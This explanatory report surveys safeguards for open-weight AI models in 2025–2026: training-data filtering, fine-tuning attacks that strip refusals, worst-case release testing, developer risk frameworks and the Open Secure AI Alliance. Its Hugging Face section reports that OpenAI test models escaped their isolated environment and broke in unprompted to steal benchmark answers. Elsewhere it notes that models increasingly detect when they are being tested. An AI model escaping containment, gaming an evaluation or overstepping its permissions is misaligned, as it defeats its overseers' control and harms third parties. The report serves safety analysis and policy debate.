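6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

By the same rule, training the model from scratch took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, 1,800 times as many as the attack. The attack ran for about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which would cost roughly 100 dollars at an assumed rental price of 3 dollars per processor-hour. The filtered models were still resisting when the attack ended, so this is an estimate of what the filter withstood, not of what it would take to defeat it. But O'Brien and colleagues conceded that 300 million tokens is not very much, and that an attacker who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands more at little extra cost.

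The estimate excludes the price of the data, which may be the larger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models with documents already collected by the creators of WMDP, who had spent over 200,000 dollars on their datasets and tests. O'Brien's team thought that assembling good material for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, and that truly dangerous material could be even harder to find. The estimate also excludes failed attempts and the attacker's time.

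Withholding training data is a weaker safeguard when the data is easy to obtain elsewhere. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, excluded viral genomes from its training data for safety. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on the excluded genomes improved some of the model's dual-use capabilities, which have both beneficial and harmful uses.

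Later experiments suggest that developers could make relearning harder still. In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi trained small models on filtered data while periodically making them worse at predicting the unwanted text. They used medical papers as a harmless stand-in for dangerous material. To bring a 1-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as when the developer had only filtered the data. Stronger suppression also made the models somewhat worse on text they were meant to learn, though this trade-off improved with model size.

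### Information in the prompt, and knowledge that honest users lose

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well with the relevant abstract in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model blocked this, but no combination of defences held up when models were fine-tuned and then given the same open-book test.

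How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the document. The researchers pointed out that a user who can find the right paper could read it themselves. The model may then offer little extra help. But an expert knows better than a novice what to search for and how to combine the results, and a model trained without filtering may have the same advantage over a filtered one. If so, filtering would still reduce what an AI agent with web access could do. Researchers have not yet tested this properly on large models.

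Filtering also takes knowledge away from honest users, such as vaccine researchers. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a developer could restore the missing knowledge fairly efficiently by training the model on the removed material, while an outsider would find this expensive. The developer could then offer the restored model to vetted researchers and publish only the filtered one. Another technique confines dangerous knowledge to a small set of parameters during training, so the developer can delete those parameters from the public version and keep a complete version for trusted users.

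Both arrangements let the developer decide who may know what, and supporters of open weights dislike that concentration of control. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censors, points out that the same filtering can suppress any information its operator considers unwanted. It cites reports that Chinese companies already filter politically "problematic" material out of their training data. This risk is a good reason for developers to describe publicly what they remove, though it does not make it wrong to filter information about biological weapons. O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material without saying precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

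### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI applied the idea to hacking in Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the most capable open-weight models. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the company had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. Moonshot said it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models could do. It also trained a version that kept the cyberattack material and compared the models on an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws.

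| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot's cuts doubled the share of tasks that the new model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model it released still scored 47.7 percentage points higher than Kimi K3, compared with 57.2 without the cuts, so the cuts removed about a sixth of the increase in hacking ability.

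Moonshot still deserves credit for publishing the comparison and for its restraint, which lowered its score on a skill that some customers want. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a review of the release, Maier (2026) called the company's account unusually frank for a model launch. The released model's marginal risk was probably smaller than the 81% suggests, because a hacker could instead choose DeepSeek's open model, which scored slightly higher.

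Kimi K3.1 Pro is only a partial test of data filtering. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the data cuts probably affected only the later training. Whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking from its original data would still be in the weights. The models in *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, never saw the filtered documents. Moonshot's scores are also for the model as released, and do not measure how much of the lost skill a hostile user could restore by fine-tuning.

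The stakes are higher than they were for Llama 2. The UK AI Security Institute warned that the growing cyber capabilities of open models created "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. The institute gave this warning even though government tests had found Kimi K3 well behind the leading US models at exploiting software flaws. On Moonshot's test, the next model in the series solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3.

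### Why biology may filter better than hacking

Dangerous biology depends heavily on specific facts that appear in a fairly small part of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues suspected that filtering works for such precise knowledge but fails for general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crime, which a model can learn from almost any part of the data. They based this partly on other teams' experiments, in which filtering out toxic text had not made models reliably safer.

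Hacking seems to fall in between. It draws on specific facts about known flaws, but also on the ability to read code, notice mistakes and test ideas, which a model learns from ordinary programming. A developer cannot remove that ability without ruining the model as a coding assistant. A model can also improve at hacking by trial and error, because a computer can check at once whether an exploit worked, whereas much of biology has to be tested in a laboratory.

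The Kimi figures fit this explanation. Moonshot removed the cyberattack material and gave the model far more training on coding and other practical tasks, yet the model's exploit score rose from 33.3% to 81%. Much of the skill must have come from elsewhere, most likely the general training. TAR's low cybersecurity scores in 2024 are not strong evidence against this, because they came from multiple-choice questions and did not involve breaking into anything.

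*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that hazardous and harmless knowledge share vocabulary and concepts, in biology as well as in other fields, so a keyword filter cannot separate them. It proposes leaving dangerous sentences in the training data but marking them, so that the model can learn to refuse questions about them and still answer harmless ones. This might suit a company that hosts its own model, but with open weights, the dangerous knowledge would remain in every download, and a hostile user could try to extract it.

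Filtering has also failed in biology when developers used different methods. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite one ineffective attempt with gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models, and report that filtering out narrower scientific topics has worked less well than removing a whole field. They list the separation of offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question. In experiments with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering removed more ability from the larger ones, but Casper and colleagues thought that still larger models might need more thorough filtering because they learn more from each example.

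### Two assessments in 2026

The 22 authors on the paper by Casper and colleagues include contributors to TAR, to the critique of it and to *Deep Ignorance*, along with Elizabeth Seger, who had led the 2023 case for caution about open release. They described 16 unsolved technical problems, and reported that the best unlearning methods had withstood only several hundred steps of fine-tuning when other researchers attacked them, although developers often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands of examples.

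Casper and colleagues also concluded that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make removing it burdensome. They weren't sure that even this was possible. Thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and nobody knows how much the difficulty of obtaining data would hinder an attacker. Most tests had covered only fine-tuning, not other ways to modify a model. People had already fine-tuned and shared thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

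They said that tools such as input and output filters can be "very valuable to release alongside open-weight models". But they left such filters out of their list of safeguards with distinct value for open models because, like the UK AI Security Institute, they considered the filters trivial to disable.

Singapore convened a larger group in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. More than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of Meta and Alibaba, contributed to the resulting Singapore Consensus. They described careful filtering of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. They also called for unlearning methods that survive retraining and for tools to trace harmful models in circulation.

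The contributors did not expect these measures to be enough, because prevention alone is unreliable once the weights are public. They wanted society to prepare for misuse as well, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and patching software faster. They also wanted developers to test before release what a model could do if someone retrained it for harm.

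## Testing models with their safeguards removed, 2025 to 2026

Some developers had already begun to run the kind of test that the Singapore contributors asked for. This worst-case test measures, before release, what a model can do after someone has removed its safeguards. OpenAI ran one on gpt-oss in 2025, and Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, ran one on its Inkling model in 2026. Both companies accepted that a hostile user can remove a model's refusals, but argued that their models were safe enough to release because, even without refusals, the models added little to the harm that existing ones made possible.

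Testing a model with its safeguards removed addresses the criticisms made in 2023 more directly than a guard classifier does, because it assumes a hostile user with a private copy of the model. But the result depends on which models the developer chooses for comparison, and a good result for one model does not apply to a stronger one.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes and studied the larger, which has about 120 billion parameters. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explained that they did not simply count refusals, as Google and Meta had done for earlier open models, because a refusal rate describes the model as released, and a determined attacker would change it first. OpenAI's researchers therefore made private copies of gpt-oss that refused almost nothing and trained them to be as capable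 as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

They assumed an attacker with technical experts and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but not enough to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. This attacker is far stronger than the one in the 2023 fine-tuning experiments.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the two questions behind the release decision. The first was whether hostile fine-tuning could raise the model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. Under OpenAI's risk policy, a model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

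For the first question, the researchers compared the fine-tuned copies with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. For the second, they used DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open models from Chinese companies.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge that is hard to look up | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
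| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four biology tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level hacking exercises | Lower | Not compared |

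The fine-tuned model did better than the human experts on the long written answers but worse than them at finding mistakes in protocols. The results of this second test, on troubleshooting, are the least comfortable for OpenAI. Biologists wrote its questions from protocols they had used themselves and that nobody could find online, so it is harder to pass by searching. Even the original gpt-oss clearly beat the other open models on it.

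Hostile fine-tuning helped much less with hacking. The released model had never refused the hacking exercises, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove, and most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses such as wasting time on slow commands or stopping too soon. In simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed a single exercise without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live system probably could not.

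OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body, concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either area, even after this fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

The two comparisons probably err in opposite directions. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open models or give them the same tools, so gpt-oss may look like a bigger advance over them than it was. The comparison with o3 probably makes gpt-oss look less risky relative to o3 than it is. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent the most an attacker could get by evading the closed model's safeguards. In practice, an attacker would probably get less from o3 than these scores suggest, because OpenAI can monitor how people use it and close their accounts, which it cannot do when someone runs gpt-oss on their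 own computer.

Wallace and colleagues also admitted that they might have underestimated the worst case, because their training data was limited and their tools were basic. They had not tried to restore the biological material that OpenAI filtered out of the original training data, although the filtering seemed to have little effect on the model's biology scores.

Still, OpenAI's study was roughly what Seger and colleagues had asked for in 2023, and the UK AI Security Institute recommended similar tests the same month the study came out. They supported such tests in general and were not judging gpt-oss, but OpenAI had clearly moved towards the critics' way of judging a release.

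The result also reflected what models could do at the time. In July 2025, weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI began treating a closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High capability in biology. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might reach that level if progress continued at a similar pace, and that developers would then probably need new ways to release them safely.

### The safety gap

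Few developers can afford a study like OpenAI's. A month earlier, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, had published free software for a simpler version with their paper *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. They wanted to measure how much of a model's apparent safety depends on safeguards that a user can remove.

They combined the model's accuracy on WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark of weapons-related knowledge that TAR's developers also used, with its compliance rate, meaning the share of dangerous requests it answers. They wrote 1,111 such requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks with the help of a language model, and used Meta's Llama Guard to discard the harmless ones.

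effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

safety gap = effective dangerous capability without safeguards − the same with safeguards

Dombrowski and colleagues applied this to Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with model size from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Most of the released models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, but without safeguards they complied with up to 95%. The table uses those accuracies and assumes compliance of exactly 5% and 95% to show how the measure behaves.

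| Model | Accuracy | With safeguards | Without safeguards | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest (1 billion parameters) | 55% | 0.028 | 0.523 | 0.495 |
| Largest (405 billion) | 85% | 0.043 | 0.808 | 0.765 |

The two models look about equally safe with safeguards in place, but the larger one is much more dangerous without them because it contains more knowledge. The measured results followed the same pattern, and the gap between results with and without safeguards widened as the models grew. Testing only the released version therefore becomes more misleading as models improve.

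The scores are rough. WMDP's questions are harmless, so the scores overstate the danger if models are worse at answering dangerous ones. Guessing also inflates accuracy, as O'Brien and colleagues found with the same biology questions. The trend is more credible than any single score, but Dombrowski and colleagues studied only Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and neither family had safeguards designed to resist tampering.

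They criticized other developers, finding no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested these model families with the safeguards removed. Meta had mentioned evaluations for chemical, biological and nuclear threats but had not reported the methods or results.

### Inkling and the plan for staged release

Thinking Machines Lab, led by Mira Murati, released Inkling, its first open-weight model, in July 2026. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, reported that the model had 975 billion parameters, of which it used 41 billion at a time, and that the company did not present it as the strongest model available. The company planned to release a smaller version, Inkling-Small, once it had finished testing it.

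Thinking Machines wrote in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that refusals "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" in an open-weight release. It based its release decision mainly on whether Inkling's weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It also considered whether the model's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, might make harmful abilities easier to use.

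The company's own staff tested for three kinds of problem:

- Dangerous knowledge and skills in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including whether the model could apply what it knew in realistic settings.
- General misuse, both in direct requests and when the model worked as an agent with tools.
- Harmful text, images and audio in 17 languages, with harmless lookalikes mixed in to catch needless refusals.

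Four outside organisations had early access to the model. Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules on misuse. Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and cybersecurity. Apollo Research looked for signs that the model might escape human control, such as scheming, sabotage, or detecting that it was being tested.

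The company then fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests of weapons and hacking skills. It reported that these versions gave no new help with such tasks and remained comparable to existing open models. By the company's description, the fine-tuning only removed refusals, whereas OpenAI had also trained its model to be better at biology and hacking. The company's test was therefore a less severe test of the worst case.

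Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. The choice of testers supports this conclusion, especially FAR.AI, whose researchers had criticised other developers for neglecting such tests. But the company published no scores, so readers cannot tell whether "comparable" meant slightly below the best open model or slightly above it. OpenAI had at least published its figures and margins of error. Willison, who liked the release overall, also found Inkling's model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies.

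For stronger models, the company proposed a staged release. A small group would first use the model through an API, then the public would get monitored access, and the weights might follow. Between those steps, the company could let customers fine-tune the model on its own servers, where it could watch for misuse and cut people off. Security specialists could use the early stages to repair their systems, and vetted safety researchers could study the model's internals. At each step, the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supported.

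Seger and colleagues had asked for much the same thing in 2023. The plan also suits the company commercially, because it sells Tinker, a fine-tuning service of the kind it recommends as a middle stage. That is no reason to reject the idea, since a developer that hosts fine-tuning keeps control that it would give up by publishing the weights.

The larger problem is that the plan has no thresholds yet. Thinking Machines listed several questions that it had not answered:

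- What evidence should justify moving to the next stage?
- How should uncertainty affect the decision?
- What changes in a model's abilities or accessibility should halt the process?
- How can anyone measure whether society is ready?

It promised a fuller framework with conditions for stopping. Until it publishes one, an outsider cannot predict which model the company would hold back.

### Meta's rules for open releases

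Meta came to run similar tests less directly. In an open letter of July 2024, Zuckerberg argued that open-source AI would be safer than the alternatives, partly because outsiders could inspect it. The letter set no threshold at which Meta would hold a model back, but Meta had agreed to define such thresholds when it signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments that May.

In its Frontier AI Framework, published in February, Meta (2025) defined the outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill, and the "threat scenarios" that might lead to them. It then set three levels of risk based on what a model would contribute to those scenarios. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, called Meta's acknowledgement that some models might be too dangerous to release "a refreshing concession", but criticised the framework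 for covering only misuse by people and ignoring the dangers of AI agents.

In April 2026 Meta replaced the framework with Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, and the headline commitments changed.

| Risk level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate (later "moderate or lower") | Release | Deploy |

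This looks like a retreat, although Meta called the new version "more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Both descriptions are partly right. Under the 2025 framework, staff already had to reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk, after which Meta could presumably have released it. The new version also covers more models. A model used to count as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning that the scenario would not happen without it. Now a model is high risk if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to one. Meta also added loss of control as a risk area, which partly addresses the Center for AI Policy's complaint. But it dropped the words "stop" and "do not release", which outsiders could have held it to more easily.

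Meta's 2026 version is stricter about testing for open releases. In 2025 Meta promised to take account of tools an attacker might add to a model. It now says it will train the model in the dangerous areas before publishing weights, to estimate the upper limit of its abilities. This is essentially OpenAI's approach. Meta also promises to update a model's published safety report if the model moves from closed to open release.

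Under its cybersecurity rules, for example, Meta gives the model ten tries at each of a set of simple hacking exercises. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates it high and does not deploy it until it has undergone more realistic tests, such as breaking into a defended network. For an open release, the model has to take these tests after extra fine-tuning.

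The rules on mitigations may matter even more. Meta must show that its mitigations reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk against realistic attackers, and for open weights it counts people who can retrain the model among those attackers. No safeguard built into a model's weights has reliably withstood retraining. Read literally, the framework therefore still bars Meta from publishing the weights of a high-risk model, even though the high-risk label no longer includes an explicit ban.

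In Meta's example of an acceptable result in biology, a model responds safely to at least 80% of dangerous requests, and to at least 40% under a typical range of attacks. A model could pass that test and still stop refusing dangerous requests after a little fine-tuning. Meta says it may require more where the form of deployment raises the risk, and an open release would clearly qualify. Its chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk makes the decision.

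Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* rates that open model as moderate or lower for chemical and biological risk, so publishing the weights easily fit the framework in that area. By contrast, Meta (2026) reported in July that Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, had reached the high-risk threshold before mitigations, though not for loss of control. Meta released it after finding that several layers of safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower. If Meta published the model's weights, any of those safeguards that run on its servers would not be included.

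A month later, Meta promised to release the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). On 15 October it released an open model with 816 billion parameters from the same family, which *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes as intended for coding and work as an agent. Under Meta's rules, such a release is justified only if the model stays below the high-risk threshold after hostile fine-tuning, or if the safeguards in its weights survive that fine-tuning. Research on tamper resistance indicates that the second condition is very hard to meet.

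Meta has not promised to release every model openly. Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* that Zuckerberg expected the risks of superintelligence to limit what Meta could release openly. In September 2026, Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

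Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, raised a broader objection after Zuckerberg renewed his case for open models in August 2026. He noted that AI models, one of them Meta's, had recently hacked other companies, asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far smarter, and called for a pause in advanced AI development (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). He objected to building such systems, whether or not Meta publishes their weights, so a test for misuse would not satisfy him.

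### Marginal risk and how small steps add up

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied on marginal risk. The idea has an academic basis in the work of Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, who proposed a method for estimating it. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps:

1. Specify the threat.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
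3. Examine the existing defences.
4. Present evidence of the extra risk from releasing the weights.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against that extra risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues found that in 2024 there was too little research to properly estimate the marginal risk for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also argued that many disputes arose because people examined different steps and made different assumptions. The later worst-case tests provide some of the missing evidence, mainly for the fourth step. They provide much less evidence about whether hospitals or software companies could cope with what a model without its safeguards can do.

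The basic reasoning is sound, because withholding a model gives little protection if anyone can already download an equally dangerous one, and it deprives honest users of the model's benefits. But each new model may be slightly more dangerous than the last, and Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that a series of open releases could push capabilities to High or beyond without any single large jump.

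Suppose that a model scoring 70 on some test would give attackers serious help, and that the best open model scores 50. Suppose also that every developer releases a new model only if, without safeguards, it scores no more than 3 points above the best open model available.

| Release | Score | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 56 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 62 | 3 | 12 |
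| 6 | 68 | 3 | 18 |
| 7 | 71 | 3 | 21 |

All seven developers could truthfully report a small marginal risk, even though the seventh release passes the danger point. The baseline never falls, because nobody can withdraw the earlier models. A test might also miss the added risk from a single release. Some of OpenAI's scores had margins of error of several points, about as large as its fine-tuned model's lead of 3 to 5 points over DeepSeek R1 on SecureBio's tests.

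Comparing each model with the latest open one means that each release can raise the baseline for the next. In their second step, Kapoor and colleagues start from the risk that would exist without any open models, so earlier open releases do not raise the baseline. A developer can also set an absolute limit, as OpenAI did with its High threshold, so gpt-oss had to pass an absolute test as well as a relative one. Thinking Machines relied mainly on the relative comparison for Inkling, though it agreed that not advancing the frontier of dangerous abilities was "not sufficient" to make a release safe.

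Meta's framework has moved part of the way towards a fixed baseline. The 2025 version counted an outcome as catastrophic only if people could not already cause it with existing tools. The 2026 version specifies existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI", so an outcome no longer drops off the list because a rival releases a new model. But when Meta runs experiments to measure how much a model helps people, its definition still allows the comparison group to use existing AI models. Those results could still drift upwards, as in the example.

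The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the consultancy Concordia AI, argues that a comparison on the day of release does not settle how much harm a model could cause later, because users may fine-tune it further. Testing is also becoming less reliable because advanced models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Developers may therefore need to reassess models they have already published, even though they can no longer withdraw them.

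An absolute limit also has a weakness, because it binds only the developers who accept it. Once one company has published a model that scores 71, the next can fairly say that releasing another model with that score adds almost no risk. Moonshot was in a similar position with Kimi K3.1 Pro, since hackers could already download a DeepSeek model that scored slightly higher. A limit protects people best while every capable developer's models are still below it, and keeping them there would require an agreement between competitors in several countries.

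The capability level at which a model becomes dangerous can also change. If software companies fix their products faster, a model that would have caused serious damage last year may cause less today. Thinking Machines gave this as a reason to reconsider models it had held back. The same seven releases could be tolerable if defences improved at least as fast as the models' scores. In cybersecurity, that depends partly on whether defenders can use open models before attackers do.

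## The Open Secure AI Alliance and the case for defenders, July 2026 onward

In July 2026, supporters of open weights centred their case on the needs of defenders. AI models had broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and the company had used an open-weight Chinese model to investigate the break-in. Nvidia and other companies argued that everyone who defends a computer network needs access to such models. On 27 July they founded the Open Secure AI Alliance to share free security tools for AI agents. Critics doubted that defenders would gain more from open weights than attackers would.

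### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an AI agent system had carried out from start to finish. The agents had stolen credentials, such as access keys, and reached a limited set of internal datasets. Hugging Face did not yet know whose model the agents used.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models were its own. It had been testing them on a benchmark of hacking skills and had reduced some safeguards to measure their full ability. The models got out of their isolated test environment, reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's answers, and broke in to steal them, although nobody had told them to. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed most of the intrusion to a research model the company had never meant to release.

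The attack came from closed models run by their own developer, so it was not a misuse of open weights. But OpenAI expected many other models, including open ones, to reach similar capabilities soon.

Supporters of open weights drew their argument from the investigation. Hugging Face wanted AI agents to read a log of more than 17,000 actions, reconstruct the timeline and separate real damage from decoys. It first sent the material to leading closed models through their APIs, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained many real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials left the company's systems.

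Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident. It added that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

Hugging Face's disclosure credits its existing monitoring system with detecting the intrusion and mentions GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, only for the analysis that followed. Some later accounts gave the model a larger role. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reported that the company could detect the intrusion only with GLM-5.2.

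### Who signed the letter and who joined the Alliance

The open letter came first, on 24 July. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, news reports four days earlier had described a renewed push in the Trump administration to ban Chinese models. Without mentioning China, the signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They said these models lower costs, strengthen competition and give customers control over their own data.

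They also conceded much of what critics had said in 2023. They wrote that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that a developer loses control of the weights on release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still considered a ban the wrong response, arguing that attackers use advanced AI and defenders need comparable models to keep up.

The first version, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend. OpenAI had changed position quickly, since Axios had published *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) only on 22 July. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August, and a day later Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026)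 put the number above 270.

The Alliance grew almost as fast.

| Date in 2026 | Open letter | Open Secure AI Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July | 25 signatories | Not yet founded |
| 27 July | OpenAI and Google have signed | 37 members, led by Nvidia |
| 2 to 4 August | 235, then more than 270 | More than 120, with Amazon and Visa among the newest |

The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) listed all the launch-day members, including Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face, Cisco, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Thinking Machines Lab, which had tested Inkling without its refusals before releasing it, was also a founding member. By October, a longer membership list included Mistral, Mozilla, Intel and EleutherAI.

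Several important developers were still missing from the Alliance in October. Google, OpenAI and Meta had signed the letter but were not on the Alliance's list, although Meta had co-founded the earlier AI Alliance with IBM. Anthropic had neither signed the letter nor joined the Alliance, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) called it the only frontier lab to decline the letter. Z.AI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were also absent from both lists. Z.AI made GLM-5.2, the Alliance's best example of an open model helping a defender, so the members' agreements about safeguards will not bind the company behind that model.

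### What the tools protect against

NVIDIA argued in the founding statement, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*, that an agent's safety depends on much more than its model, including the harness (the software that gives the model its tools and manages its work), permissions, logs and guardrails. Meta had justified its toolkit in much the same way, but most of its tools inspected a model's inputs or outputs, while many of the Alliance's tools protect the systems that an agent might attack.

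| Item and contributor | What it does | Threat it meets | Does it limit misuse of a downloaded model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE/SPIRE (HPE is a contributor) | Gives each agent or service an identity that other programs can verify cryptographically | Impostor programs reaching company systems | No, but it can help keep a hostile agent out of a protected system |
| OpenShell (Nvidia) | Isolates an agent and restricts what it can see and do | An agent that strays or that an attacker hijacks | Only while the person running the agent keeps it on |
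| Safetensors (Hugging Face) | Stores model weights in a format that cannot run code when opened | Malicious code hidden in model files | No |
| Lightwell (IBM and Red Hat) | Supplies digitally signed patches for open-source software | Tampered software fixes | No |
| MDASH (Microsoft) | Uses several AI agents to find bugs, debate them and prove that they are exploitable | Flaws that attackers could find first | No, but each repaired flaw leaves attackers less to exploit |
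| NOOA (Nvidia) | Lets developers write agents as ordinary, testable code | Faults in an agent that nobody notices | No |
| SAFE guidelines (a working group) | Propose a confidential way to share reports of AI security incidents | The same failure recurring at one organisation after another | No |

None of these items stops a person with a private copy of a model from removing its refusals. Identity checks and repaired software can still help against that person, which Llama Guard could not, because they are on the victim's machines, where the attacker cannot simply switch them off. They limit the damage from hacking without controlling the model, but they do little about other misuse, such as using a model to write scams or plan a biological attack.

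Each tool also covers only part of the problem. Safetensors protects files of model weights, but the intrusion at Hugging Face began with a malicious dataset. Isolation can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's models got out of an environment the company had built to contain them.

NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists the members' August contributions, including a few tools aimed at models themselves. Mistral released Shieldstral, a guard classifier. NVIDIA offered Garak, a scanner that tests a model for data leaks, prompt injection and jailbreaks before a company deploys it. Cognition, which makes coding agents, released an evaluation of the alignment and security risks in models derived from open ones, and reported that further training could reduce those risks. The work is useful to companies that adapt downloaded models, but further training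 can also undo such improvements.

### How NOOA works

NOOA, short for NVIDIA Labs Object-Oriented Agent, was Nvidia's main new contribution at the launch. A developer who uses it writes an agent as a single class in the programming language Python. A class bundles data with the operations that a program can perform on it. Kerravala (2026), in *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat*, explained what each part of the class does:

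- Its methods (the operations) are the things the agent can do.
- Its fields (the data) hold what the agent needs to remember.
- The descriptions that programmers write beside each method serve as prompts for the model.
- Type annotations, which specify the kind of data that a method accepts and returns, act as contracts.

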